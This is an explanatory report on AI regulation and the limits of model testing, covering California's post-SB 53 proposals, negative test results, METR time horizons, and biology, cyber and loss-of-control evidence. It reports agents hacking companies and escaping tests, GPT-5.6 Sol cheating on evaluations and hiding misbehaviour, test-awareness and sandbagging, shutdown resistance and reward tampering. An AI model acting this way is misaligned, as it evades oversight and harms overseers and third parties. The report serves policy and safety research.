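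Companies would also bear the burden of proof. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, writes that a company would have to show that it complies with the rules. If it couldn't, a court could forbid it to develop further models until it did. This demand is more practical than the one in the Wingspread Statement, because a company can prove that it ran the required tests even though it cannot prove that its model is harmless. How much protection this provides depends on the quality of the tests.

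These duties would still mostly produce evidence, but two of the proposed powers go further. In an emergency, officials could order a company to shut down a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the system. The order would take effect at once, though the company could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the danger had passed. This power relies on the reporting duties because officials need to know about an incident before they can stop it.

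The other power concerns companies that use AI to build better AI. Every three months, they would report how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. This recommendation follows the evidence-first approach most closely of all, because the same reports would show whether a cap was necessary and where to set it. But a company could avoid the cap by describing its research as something else, so Wiblin wants the law to define AI research carefully. He also notes that Xavier Becerra, the incoming governor, did not mention the cap when he welcomed the report.

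### What changed the state's mind

Supporters of early disclosure laws hope that the reports will reveal problems and lead to stronger rules. California proposed stronger rules less than a year after SB 53 took effect, but officials have not credited the reports in their explanations.

In his order of 18 September, which called for the recommendations, Newsom cited AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some instances undetected for months, and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products. He described SB 53 as an achievement but mentioned nothing the state had learned from a company's filing. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) likewise presented the order as a response to alarm over rogue AI, and noted that it revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. When his office announced the recommendations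 in November, it again cited recent incidents, this time dozens of cases of models escaping from test environments.

The filings are confidential, and the Government Operations Agency consulted the emergency services office that receives them, so they may have had some influence out of public view. But in his order, Newsom asked for a broader definition of reportable incidents, to cover a range of cases in which developers lose control of a model, including the recent ones. This suggests that SB 53 did not clearly cover those incidents. According to Wiblin, the new proposals would require companies to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone.

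A better definition would solve only part of the problem, because a company can report only what it knows. If its agents break into another company's computers and nobody notices for months, the first company has nothing to report until then. In the Hugging Face case, the victim gave the first public account.

Supporters of evidence-first laws can reply that testing did produce the decisive evidence, though not in the way anyone intended. Jefferson Public Radio reports that agents carried out a series of attacks this year while developers were testing their ability to hack. The fact that the agents left the test was more important than the score the developers expected from it. SB 53 also gave California an office that was already receiving reports and a set of definitions to amend, so the state's advisers did not have to start from nothing. The law seems to have made stronger rules easier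 to write, but there is little sign that its disclosures persuaded anyone to want them. This is one state's experience over one year, and a year with fewer dramatic incidents would have better tested whether routine reports can change policy.

The state can also obtain evidence by suing. In the same week as the recommendations, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the cyberattacks. Courts can order a company to hand over internal documents, so a lawsuit may reveal information missing from both the company's reports and its tests. But this can happen only after the damage is done and if there is someone to sue.

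Even when the evidence is clear, acting on it takes time. The state's recommendations are not binding, and the legislature could not take up new bills until 7 December. Wiblin explains that a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53 did. A two-thirds majority could make it effective immediately. A bill passed in a special session would need only a simple majority, but it would take effect about three months after the session ended. Wiblin fears that AI systems could be doing nearly all the work of building their successors by the summer of 2027. His forecast is uncertain, but a two-year cycle is slow even if progress is less dramatic than he fears.

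Some legislators have reached a similar conclusion. On 4 September 2026, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California urged the leading AI companies to act immediately on their own, because AI was likely to advance faster than "the current speed of government action" (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They added that such action would not replace strong public rules. The five included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53.

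## Can testing show that a dangerous capability is absent?

Companies and governments often rely on tests that found no dangerous capability. A developer may release a model without extra safeguards because the model did badly at weapons chemistry, or report to the government that it has not reached a capability threshold. Such negative results are harder to interpret than positive ones. If a model breaks into a test server once in 20 attempts, without cheating, it can break into that kind of server. If it fails all 20 times, it may lack the skill, but it may also have misunderstood the instructions, run out of time or refused to help.

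Faulty testing equipment can also lower a model's score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks. They use these to choose the software that connects the model to its tools, and they adjust that software if it causes failures unrelated to the model's ability. They often have to restart the main test as well, because the equipment breaks or a task needs fixing. A tester who skipped these steps would get lower scores and might mistake them for evidence of safety.

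### What testers have to assume

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out three assumptions that testers make when they conclude that a model is safe because it could not do their test tasks. The testers assume that they have thought of every way the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the test task could not do the dangerous task either, and that they have brought out the model's full ability.

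Suppose a company wants to know whether its model could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. It asks the model to find new flaws in the hospital's software, and the model fails. If the model could instead talk a receptionist into revealing her password, the company has overlooked a threat. If the criminal could get in through an old flaw that the hospital never fixed, the company tested the wrong task. And if the company gave the model an hour when a criminal would give it a week, the test did not bring out the model's full ability.

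Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think testers may be able to justify all three assumptions when the danger is a person misusing the model. Testers can consult people who understand criminals and can give themselves advantages that criminals lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. The assumptions are harder to justify if the attacker has the resources of a state.

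Barnett and Thiergart are much more pessimistic about testing for harm that a model causes on its own than about testing for misuse. The model might find a method that no human has considered, or succeed without the skills that the test measures. Testers would also have to draw out nearly all of the model's ability, whereas for misuse they only need to draw out more than criminals could. Barnett and Thiergart do not see how anyone can currently justify the assumptions about test tasks and elicitation when the model acts on its own.

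A developer also needs to know whether its next model will be dangerous, because some models might not be safe even to build. It can look for precursors, which are weaker skills that should appear before the dangerous one. If the current model lacks them, the developer assumes that it can safely continue. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this reasoning:

1. The testers have foreseen every threat that the next model could pose.
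2. Their tasks are a good measure of the precursor skills.
3. The dangerous skill cannot appear without the precursors.
4. The testers have brought out the precursor skills fully.
5. Enough extra computing power separates the precursors from the dangerous skill for testers to catch the warning in time.
6. The testers are tracking everything that makes models more capable, including better data and training methods.
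7. Their forecasts are accurate.

The assumptions about tasks and elicitation are about as hard to justify here as they are for an existing model. Barnett and Thiergart thought that testers might be able to track the causes of progress if developers had to report them honestly, but that nobody could justify the other assumptions in 2024. Nobody could predict whether there would be a gap between warning and danger, or how large it would be, and forecasters had no track record. Forecasters have more of a record now, since METR has spent several years tracking the length of software tasks that models can complete. But forecasters cannot tell from a steady trend in the average when a particular skill will appear.

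Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts. They say development should stop if the justification is inadequate, and that for high-risk systems the assumptions should hold "with very high probability". They also think nobody can justify some of these assumptions for models that act on their own, so the rule would in practice halt work on any such model that regulators considered high-risk. A legislature that did not want a halt could still require developers to publish their assumptions. A company would then have to state, for example, that it assumed no attacker would spend more than a week on the task, and readers could judge whether that was realistic.

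### The statistics of finding nothing

Suppose a model attempts a task ten times and fails every time. Its true success rate could still be quite high. If the rate were 26%, ten failures in a row would happen by chance about 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 26% the 95% upper bound on the success rate. For *n* independent runs without a success, the formula is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large

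If a model fails a task 300 times and never succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 1%. METR runs each task six times, and six failures give a bound of 39%. Such a high bound does not matter much for METR's average over many tasks, but it would matter to someone who cares about one particular task.

The same calculation applies to tests of how a model tends to behave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model will go beyond what the tester has authorised when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. Even ten runs would show that Astra behaved better than Sol in this test. But a model that exceeds its authority a quarter of the time could plausibly score zero in ten runs. If a model scored zero in 300 runs, the highest plausible rate would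 be about one in a hundred.

A rate of 1% is still high for a product with millions of users. If a harmful behaviour occurs once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 runs will miss it about 90% of the time (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90), but it should occur about 100 times over a million uses. A tester would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That is feasible for a short question that a computer can grade, but it would cost $3 million if each run were a long agent task costing $100.

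These figures assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use, which is often untrue of repeated runs of a single task. METR found that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. A tester who picked a task that GPT-5 always fails could run it 300 times and correctly conclude that the success rate on that task is below 1%, but would learn nothing about the tasks that GPT-5 always completes. Running 300 different tasks once each would be more informative.

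However, building a varied set of tasks takes a lot of work. METR does not report the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time, partly because measuring it accurately would require many more tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Showing that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time is just as hard.

### Gains in ability after the test

A model can become more capable after a test even if its developer never changes it, for example because someone improves the software around it. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles in unfamiliar environments, with neutral software and 99.9% with software specific to OpenAI's models. A criminal might not be able to build software as good as OpenAI's, but the difference shows how much a test with a single set-up can underestimate a model.

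Further training can also add skills to a model or stop it from refusing requests. Some companies let customers train their models through an online service, and anyone with the right equipment can train an open-weight model. A test of the original version is therefore weak evidence about the versions people will use, unless the testers tried similar training.

Users can also use more computation than the testers did. METR limits how long each run lasts and how much text the model can produce, but users might set higher limits or let the model try again. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, 50 attempts give it a 92% chance of getting in at least once. Repeated attempts help most when success is obvious, as it is with a break-in. They help less with advice about a laboratory procedure, since a novice may not be able to tell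 which of 50 answers is right.

Developers can allow for these gains with a safety margin, but Anthropic's experience suggests that they cannot yet predict how large the margin should be. A developer that runs a model only on its own computers can at least repeat the test when it adds a tool. Once it releases the weights, it no longer knows what tools people are adding.

### Access and time for outside testers

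Outside testers usually have less time and access than the developer's staff, so they are more likely to miss a dangerous capability. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) proposes three access levels to help companies and governments specify what access a tester received. Each level includes everything in the one before.

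| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the company discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Ask questions and read the answers and the model's written reasoning, with safety training and filters removed if necessary | Basic information about training data, instructions to the model, safeguards and the company's own test results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Train the model further on their own data and see how likely it is to produce each possible word | The methods behind the company's own tests and more detail about how the model runs in use | At least 20 business days |
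| AL3, "white-box" | Inspect and alter the model's internal calculations | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 suitable for a minor update, AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the result. They read the EU's Code of Practice as requiring at least AL1. In January 2026 they knew of no outside tester who had tried AL3 access on a closed model. They thought companies could already offer AL2 without much risk.

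Testers have often had far less than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They write that testers given three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A week might not be enough even for METR's standard test, which typically takes at least one or two weeks although the tasks already exist. Such a short deadline weakens the evidence when testers find nothing, but not when they find a dangerous capability.

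Deeper access helps with rare behaviours too. A tester with AL1 access has to keep asking until a one-in-10,000 answer appears. With AL2 access, she can calculate the probability of a particular answer directly, but only if she thinks to check it. Charnock and colleagues also cite research on open models in which testers who could examine or alter the internal calculations found dangerous abilities that question-and-answer testing had missed.

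Companies have reasons not to give testers deep access. Testers might leak trade secrets or ways to get past the safeguards, and supervising them takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of the risk by keeping the model's files on their own servers and limiting what each tester can see, as other industries do. This seems plausible for AL2 but less certain for AL3, since they warn that testers with that much access might be able to reconstruct parts of the model.

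Giving testers more access does not necessarily give the public more evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic stated that it did not believe AI had doubled the pace of its research, and it invited METR to check this statement. METR had four researchers spend 11 weeks at the company and found that its progress had roughly doubled in speed, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The researchers thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, the podcast host Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Even if Anthropic and METR measured progress the same way, that range includes values both below and above a doubling, so this unusually deep investigation could not settle whether Anthropic was right.

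METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep other developers from using the information to speed up their own work. METR could and did disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, but outsiders cannot check its reasoning, so the 11-week assessment raised METR's confidence more than anybody else's. Mother Jones adds that companies still decide whether to grant such access, although Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access.

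### When a model outgrows the test

A test can set an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails some of the tasks. If the model solves all of them, evaluators learn that it is at least that capable, but not how much more capable it might be. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how METR had this problem when Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of its hardest tasks.

METR reports its results as a 50% time horizon. It pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and estimates the length of task at which a model would succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours, even if the model finishes much sooner.

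In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take eight hours or longer and only five take 16 hours or longer. By February, METR was calling the suite "nearly saturated". In March it wrote that a model's true time horizon could often be half or double its estimate, and that another reasonable way of fitting the curve could lower the figure for recent models by up to 35%. In May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. METR can still show that a model above that threshold is very capable, but it can no longer say with any confidence what the model cannot do.

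Cheating made the problem worse. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. The result depended on how METR scored those attempts:

- If they counted as failures, the horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
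- If METR discarded them, it was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If they counted as successes, it was more than 270 hours.

METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when someone is barefoot and more than 3,000 when she wears boots.

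None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure treats the model as unable to do the task without cheating, although it may have found a shortcut first, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. In a hacking test, the ability to get around the rules may also be part of what the tester wants to measure.

METR released an updated version of the suite in November, with more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes the abilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure. One likely reason is cost, since METR has to pay for a week of work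 to time one expert on a 40-hour task. And because the horizon has doubled roughly every four months, tasks twice as long would keep the test useful for only about four more months.

Models also did poorly on some of the new tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that models still lack some of the judgement that research requires. But METR has much less experience with such tasks than with coding, and better instructions or software might raise the scores.

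### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it can change how the model behaves. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the result does not show how it will behave in use. A model might also perform below its ability on a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging.

Several recent models have shown signs of evaluation awareness. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anybody in tests by Apollo Research, an outside assessor, but Apollo was concerned that this might be partly because the model recognised the tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that OpenAI's system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model) reports more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than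 in GPT-6 Astra. Testers usually look for such signs in a model's written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has done so, and according to thezvi, GPT-6 Astra sometimes did. Any rate that testers measure is therefore probably a minimum.

The biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show how hard it is to identify the cause of a low score. In OpenAI's own tests, the model scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on the high-level tasks. An outside assessor, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, while another, SecureBio, found both gains and losses. Thezvi's best guess is that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. That would explain the pattern, but more simply, so would differences between the assessors' tasks. An official who read only OpenAI's results would have seen less progress than one who read only Sequitur's.

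A model's awareness that it is being tested probably undermines propensity evaluations more than capability evaluations. A model that has learned to behave well under observation will do so in any test it recognises, but a model needs some reason to hide its skill before it will fail a capability test on purpose. Testers also have more ways to check for a hidden skill. Charnock and colleagues suggest that further training and access to the model's internal calculations can reduce the risk of missing one.

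METR found the open misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring. OpenAI had noticed the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour and had told METR. This suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR added that it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to escape detection. This reasoning alone is hard to refute, because it lets a clean result count as a warning. METR says somebody would have to check inside the company whether training is making models better behaved or only better at avoiding the monitors, and it considers this impossible in an ordinary pre-release test.

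### How much a negative result is worth

A negative result is good evidence that a capability is absent if the test would probably have found it. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous skill. If the model fails a test that would detect the skill 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 2%. If the test would detect it only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 15%.

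Several moderately good tests can do as well as one excellent test. If a model fails two unrelated tests that would each detect the skill 70% of the time, the chance that it has the skill again falls to about 2%. But if both tests have the same weakness, such as a time limit that is too short, the second test leaves the chance at 7%. Testers can therefore rule out more by using different tasks, tools and methods than by repeating each other's work. Officials rarely know a test's detection rate, so they have to judge it from the testers' resources, time and access.

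Other evidence can also support a negative result. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI, it put the 50% time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes. It judged the risk to be low that the model could automate AI research or copy itself and spread without permission. The horizon was so short that even a large error would not have changed this conclusion. METR had also examined a similar model before, and it found no important changes in what the new one had access to or in how OpenAI had designed and trained it.

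METR also reached a negative conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it trusted none of its own three estimates. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research, because other test scores and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. This argument is reasonable but weaker, because OpenAI supplied the other scores and trends predict sudden jumps poorly. OpenAI also had a legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information, though METR reports that it did not change its conclusions after the company's review. METR warned the public not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

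Barnett and Thiergart would still run tests whose assumptions nobody can justify, but would not let developers use the results to argue that a model is safe. A developer can usually defend a narrower claim, such as that the model failed all 300 varied tasks when given certain tools and a week for each. Such a claim is most useful while the model is far below the threshold. Once a model passes most of the tests, as Anthropic's models now do with the quick biology tests, the developer no longer has a negative result to cite and has to base the case for release on the safeguards.

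## Do test results predict harm outside the test?

A model that does well in a test of dangerous skills may be of little use to a criminal, and one that does badly may still cause harm. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, attributes this evaluation gap to inflated test scores and to test environments that differ materially from the real world.

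A test result may fail to predict harm because the test doesn't measure what people say it measures, or because the result doesn't carry over to real conditions. A theory exam measures the wrong thing if a learner driver can pass it by memorising the answers without understanding the rules of the road. Even a learner who does understand the rules may skid on a wet motorway.

### Matching the claim to the test

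*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), offers a three-step method for answering the first question. The reader first decides whether the claim is about a criterion, which testers can measure directly (such as accuracy at arithmetic), or a construct, which is abstract (such as intelligence). Claims about constructs need much more evidence. The reader then states the claim precisely and, finally, checks whether the evidence supports it.

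For the last step, Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish five kinds of validity:

- Content validity: the test covers all the relevant cases.
- Criterion validity: its results agree with a standard that people already trust.
- Construct validity: it measures the ability in question and not something else, such as exam technique.
- External validity: the results hold in other settings.
- Consequential validity: the people who use the scores have considered what effects this will have.

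Their example is GPQA, a set of 448 science questions so hard that experts with doctorates get only 65% right. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To claim that it can answer graduate-level questions across the specialised sciences, a developer would also need results from other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and from questions without a list of options. The same score gives little support for the claim that the model reasons like a graduate student.

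Salaudeen and colleagues want governments to make developers state which claims their evaluations support, and why, before anyone uses a model in a critical field such as healthcare. This would be a small burden on developers and would make exaggerated claims easier to spot. It would not settle every dispute, since Salaudeen and colleagues describe their own ratings of GPQA as subjective.

### Biology: expert answers and novice hands

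The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) has 279 questions about laboratory methods and about experiments that have gone wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. Models outperform human experts on the test, according to *ABC-Bench* (2026), a paper that introduces a different biology test. In a post for METR (2026), a researcher who worked on the laboratory trial described below reports more specifically that, in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

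A high score on a virology test is good evidence that a model can answer hard questions about virology. It is also some evidence that the model could help a trained virologist, who would know what to ask. It is much weaker evidence that the model could help a novice, which is the claim that matters most for policy. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, whereas a novice would first have to notice that something had gone wrong and describe it.

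Even a claim about how a model did on the test itself needs care. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a result for only the 107 questions that don't require images, and warns readers not to treat it as a score for the whole test. Leaving out the image questions matters because a person growing cells has to judge by eye whether they are healthy.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the claim about novices directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet but no language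 models.

Participants received no protocol and no training except in safety, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. In the three core tasks, which together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, they had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and get cells to produce a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

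The researchers and a panel of outside forecasters had both expected far more people to succeed and the models to roughly double the success rate. The panel consisted of subject experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events.

| Share completing the core sequence | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
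| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

One more success among the model users would have made the two groups' success rates almost equal, so the internet group's small lead is not meaningful. The model users did better on parts of the work. For example, 68.8% of them kept their cells alive to the required standard, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, although that difference could be due to chance.

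Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This range includes a moderate hindrance, no effect and a large benefit, and they estimated an 85.5% probability of some benefit. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance, but they got broadly similar estimates with other statistical models.

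### Why the trial does not show that the models were safe

With success rates this low, the trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. Such an effect would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate itself would have required roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as the trial had.

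The participants were also not very representative of determined attackers. They had four hours of training in how to use language models, and they could not study the tasks between sessions. Forty percent of those with access to the models never uploaded a photo of their work to ask what was wrong. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials and worked on separate tasks, some simplified. So the trial doesn't show that the few who succeeded could have completed a whole project by themselves.

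The researchers' records suggest why expert-level answers helped so little. When participants asked which pieces of DNA to use, the models frequently gave wrong sequences and reagents, and novices could not tell that they were wrong. Some of the skill is also manual and visual. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Heavy users of the models did no better at growing cells than light users.

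Novices seem to gain much more from language models when the work happens on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Some participants may therefore have done little more than pass on the model's answers, which is enough for a written test but not for laboratory work.

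Lack of laboratory skill may also become less of an obstacle. In *ABC-Bench*, an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA. The trial did not test robots. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with some university training in biology could gain more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Half of the trial's participants came from biological fields. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that those with more biology experience gained more from the models, but they could check this only for the cell-growing task. Nobody in the trial had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, so the results may not apply to trained biologists.

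The trial also provides little evidence about current models. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and developers have released many more since. The trial's main lasting value is the success rate without language models, which experts had disagreed about. Later trials can compare their results with that baseline.

The METR post proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quick tests that companies run on each new model in between. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which is affordable for an AI company, but a team of four spent over a year on it. The proposal also depends on a company being able to tighten its safeguards after a bad result, so it would not work for open-weight models.

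### Cyber: an attack on an undefended network

Cyber tests can come closer to real attacks, because a simulated computer network is still a computer network. Britain's AISI built a simulated network called "The Last Ones", which imitates a company's systems. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

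AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Ten attempts give only a rough measurement, since a model with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65% could plausibly succeed three times. The Decoder, a technology news site, later reported that a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which could be due to a real improvement, luck or both.

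The range left out much of what protects a real company, including defenders watching the network and defensive software. The model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI had also given it access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once somebody had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend narrow claims of this kind.

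The lack of defenders in the range could make a large difference to a model's success rate. If a company had a 5% chance of noticing the attacker and shutting it out at each of the 32 steps, a model that never failed in the range would succeed only about 19% of the time (0.95^32 ≈ 0.19). That would reassure a single company, but a criminal who attacked a hundred such companies could expect to take over about 19. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

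There is also evidence from real software. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own code. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers.

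These figures don't show how much of the increase was due to the model. Anthropic had offered the organisations up to $100 million in credits, and with that much effort, older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited software tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model was a major advance in exploiting known flaws, where it was about seven months ahead of the trend on benchmarks, but that its advantage in finding new ones is less clear. An official who knew only that the model was "better at hacking" would not know whether defenders should prepare for attackers exploiting known flaws or finding new ones.

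Later intrusions by AI agents, such as the one at Hugging Face, are closer to the harm that AISI designed its range to warn about. Agents can evidently get into real networks as well as simulated ones. Some of these intrusions went unnoticed for months, which suggests that some real networks are also poorly monitored. The range's lack of defenders therefore did not make it irrelevant.

But these incidents don't show how well a range score predicts success against real companies. The attack on Hugging Face did not involve Mythos, and the public hears mainly about attacks that worked, so nobody can calculate a success rate from public reports. The range is also a capability evaluation, in which AISI tells the model to attack, so it could not reveal that agents might attack a company on their own initiative.

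A warning also becomes harder to check once people act on it. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, and defenders began fixing their software. If few attacks follow, the tests may have exaggerated the danger, or the precautions may have worked. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on many benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. Epoch AI replied that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

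### Loss of control: evidence from staged situations

Loss of control means that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Researchers cannot responsibly give a model a real chance to escape, so most evidence about this risk comes from studies of staged situations. In October 2026, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 such studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They looked for evidence of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, resistance to being shut down and a model's ability to make working copies of itself.

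Three of the reviewers rated each study's construct, content and external validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", using definitions from Salaudeen and colleagues' research. No study was rated "reasonable" for external validity. Only one study was strong enough overall to support a firm judgement, and it provided evidence against a model having a dangerous property, awareness of its own situation.

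Uuk and colleagues conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely loss of control is. Most of the evidence points towards the danger but has serious weaknesses.

In one study, researchers put 16 models in scenarios where they were about to be shut down, and some models took harmful action to prevent it. But the scenarios made harmful action the only way for a model to achieve its goal, so the models may have been solving a puzzle or playing a role rather than showing a general tendency to protect themselves. In another study, models that had practised exploiting easy flaws in their training went on to rewrite their own reward, the score that training is meant to increase. They did so less than 1% of the time, but further training did not eliminate the behaviour. It is unclear whether ordinary training would ever produce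 it.

The evidence on self-copying was contradictory. One study found signs that models could do it, and the other found that they fell short on the necessary subtasks. The reviewers called self-copying "speculative".

The reviewers' grades depend heavily on the rater. By their own estimate, stricter raters would call most of the eight properties speculative, while more generous ones might call strategic deception "highly plausible". The reviewers favoured influential studies, which tend to report striking results, so the evidence may look stronger than it is. They also stopped looking for studies in August 2025, so their review was already out of date on situational awareness when it was published in late 2026. They had judged that property "weakly implausible", but METR has since reported substantial signs of it in GPT-5.6 Sol. Situational awareness affects how far anybody can trust the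 other tests.

Making tests more realistic would help only up to a point, because the most realistic tests of the worst behaviour would themselves be dangerous. The agent attacks of 2026 were not staged, so nobody can dismiss them as artificial. But an incident has no control group, so it is harder to establish what caused the behaviour.

Uuk and colleagues recommend sustained investment in testing, and advise against both dismissing the risk and reacting with short-term alarm. They say regulators should prefer tests that catch a model deceiving somebody over tests in which it answers questions about itself, since it may have memorised those answers. Governments should also pay for more realistic test environments, independent evaluators and reporting of incidents after release. They concede that monitoring has limits, because the worst failures might go undetected or be irreversible.

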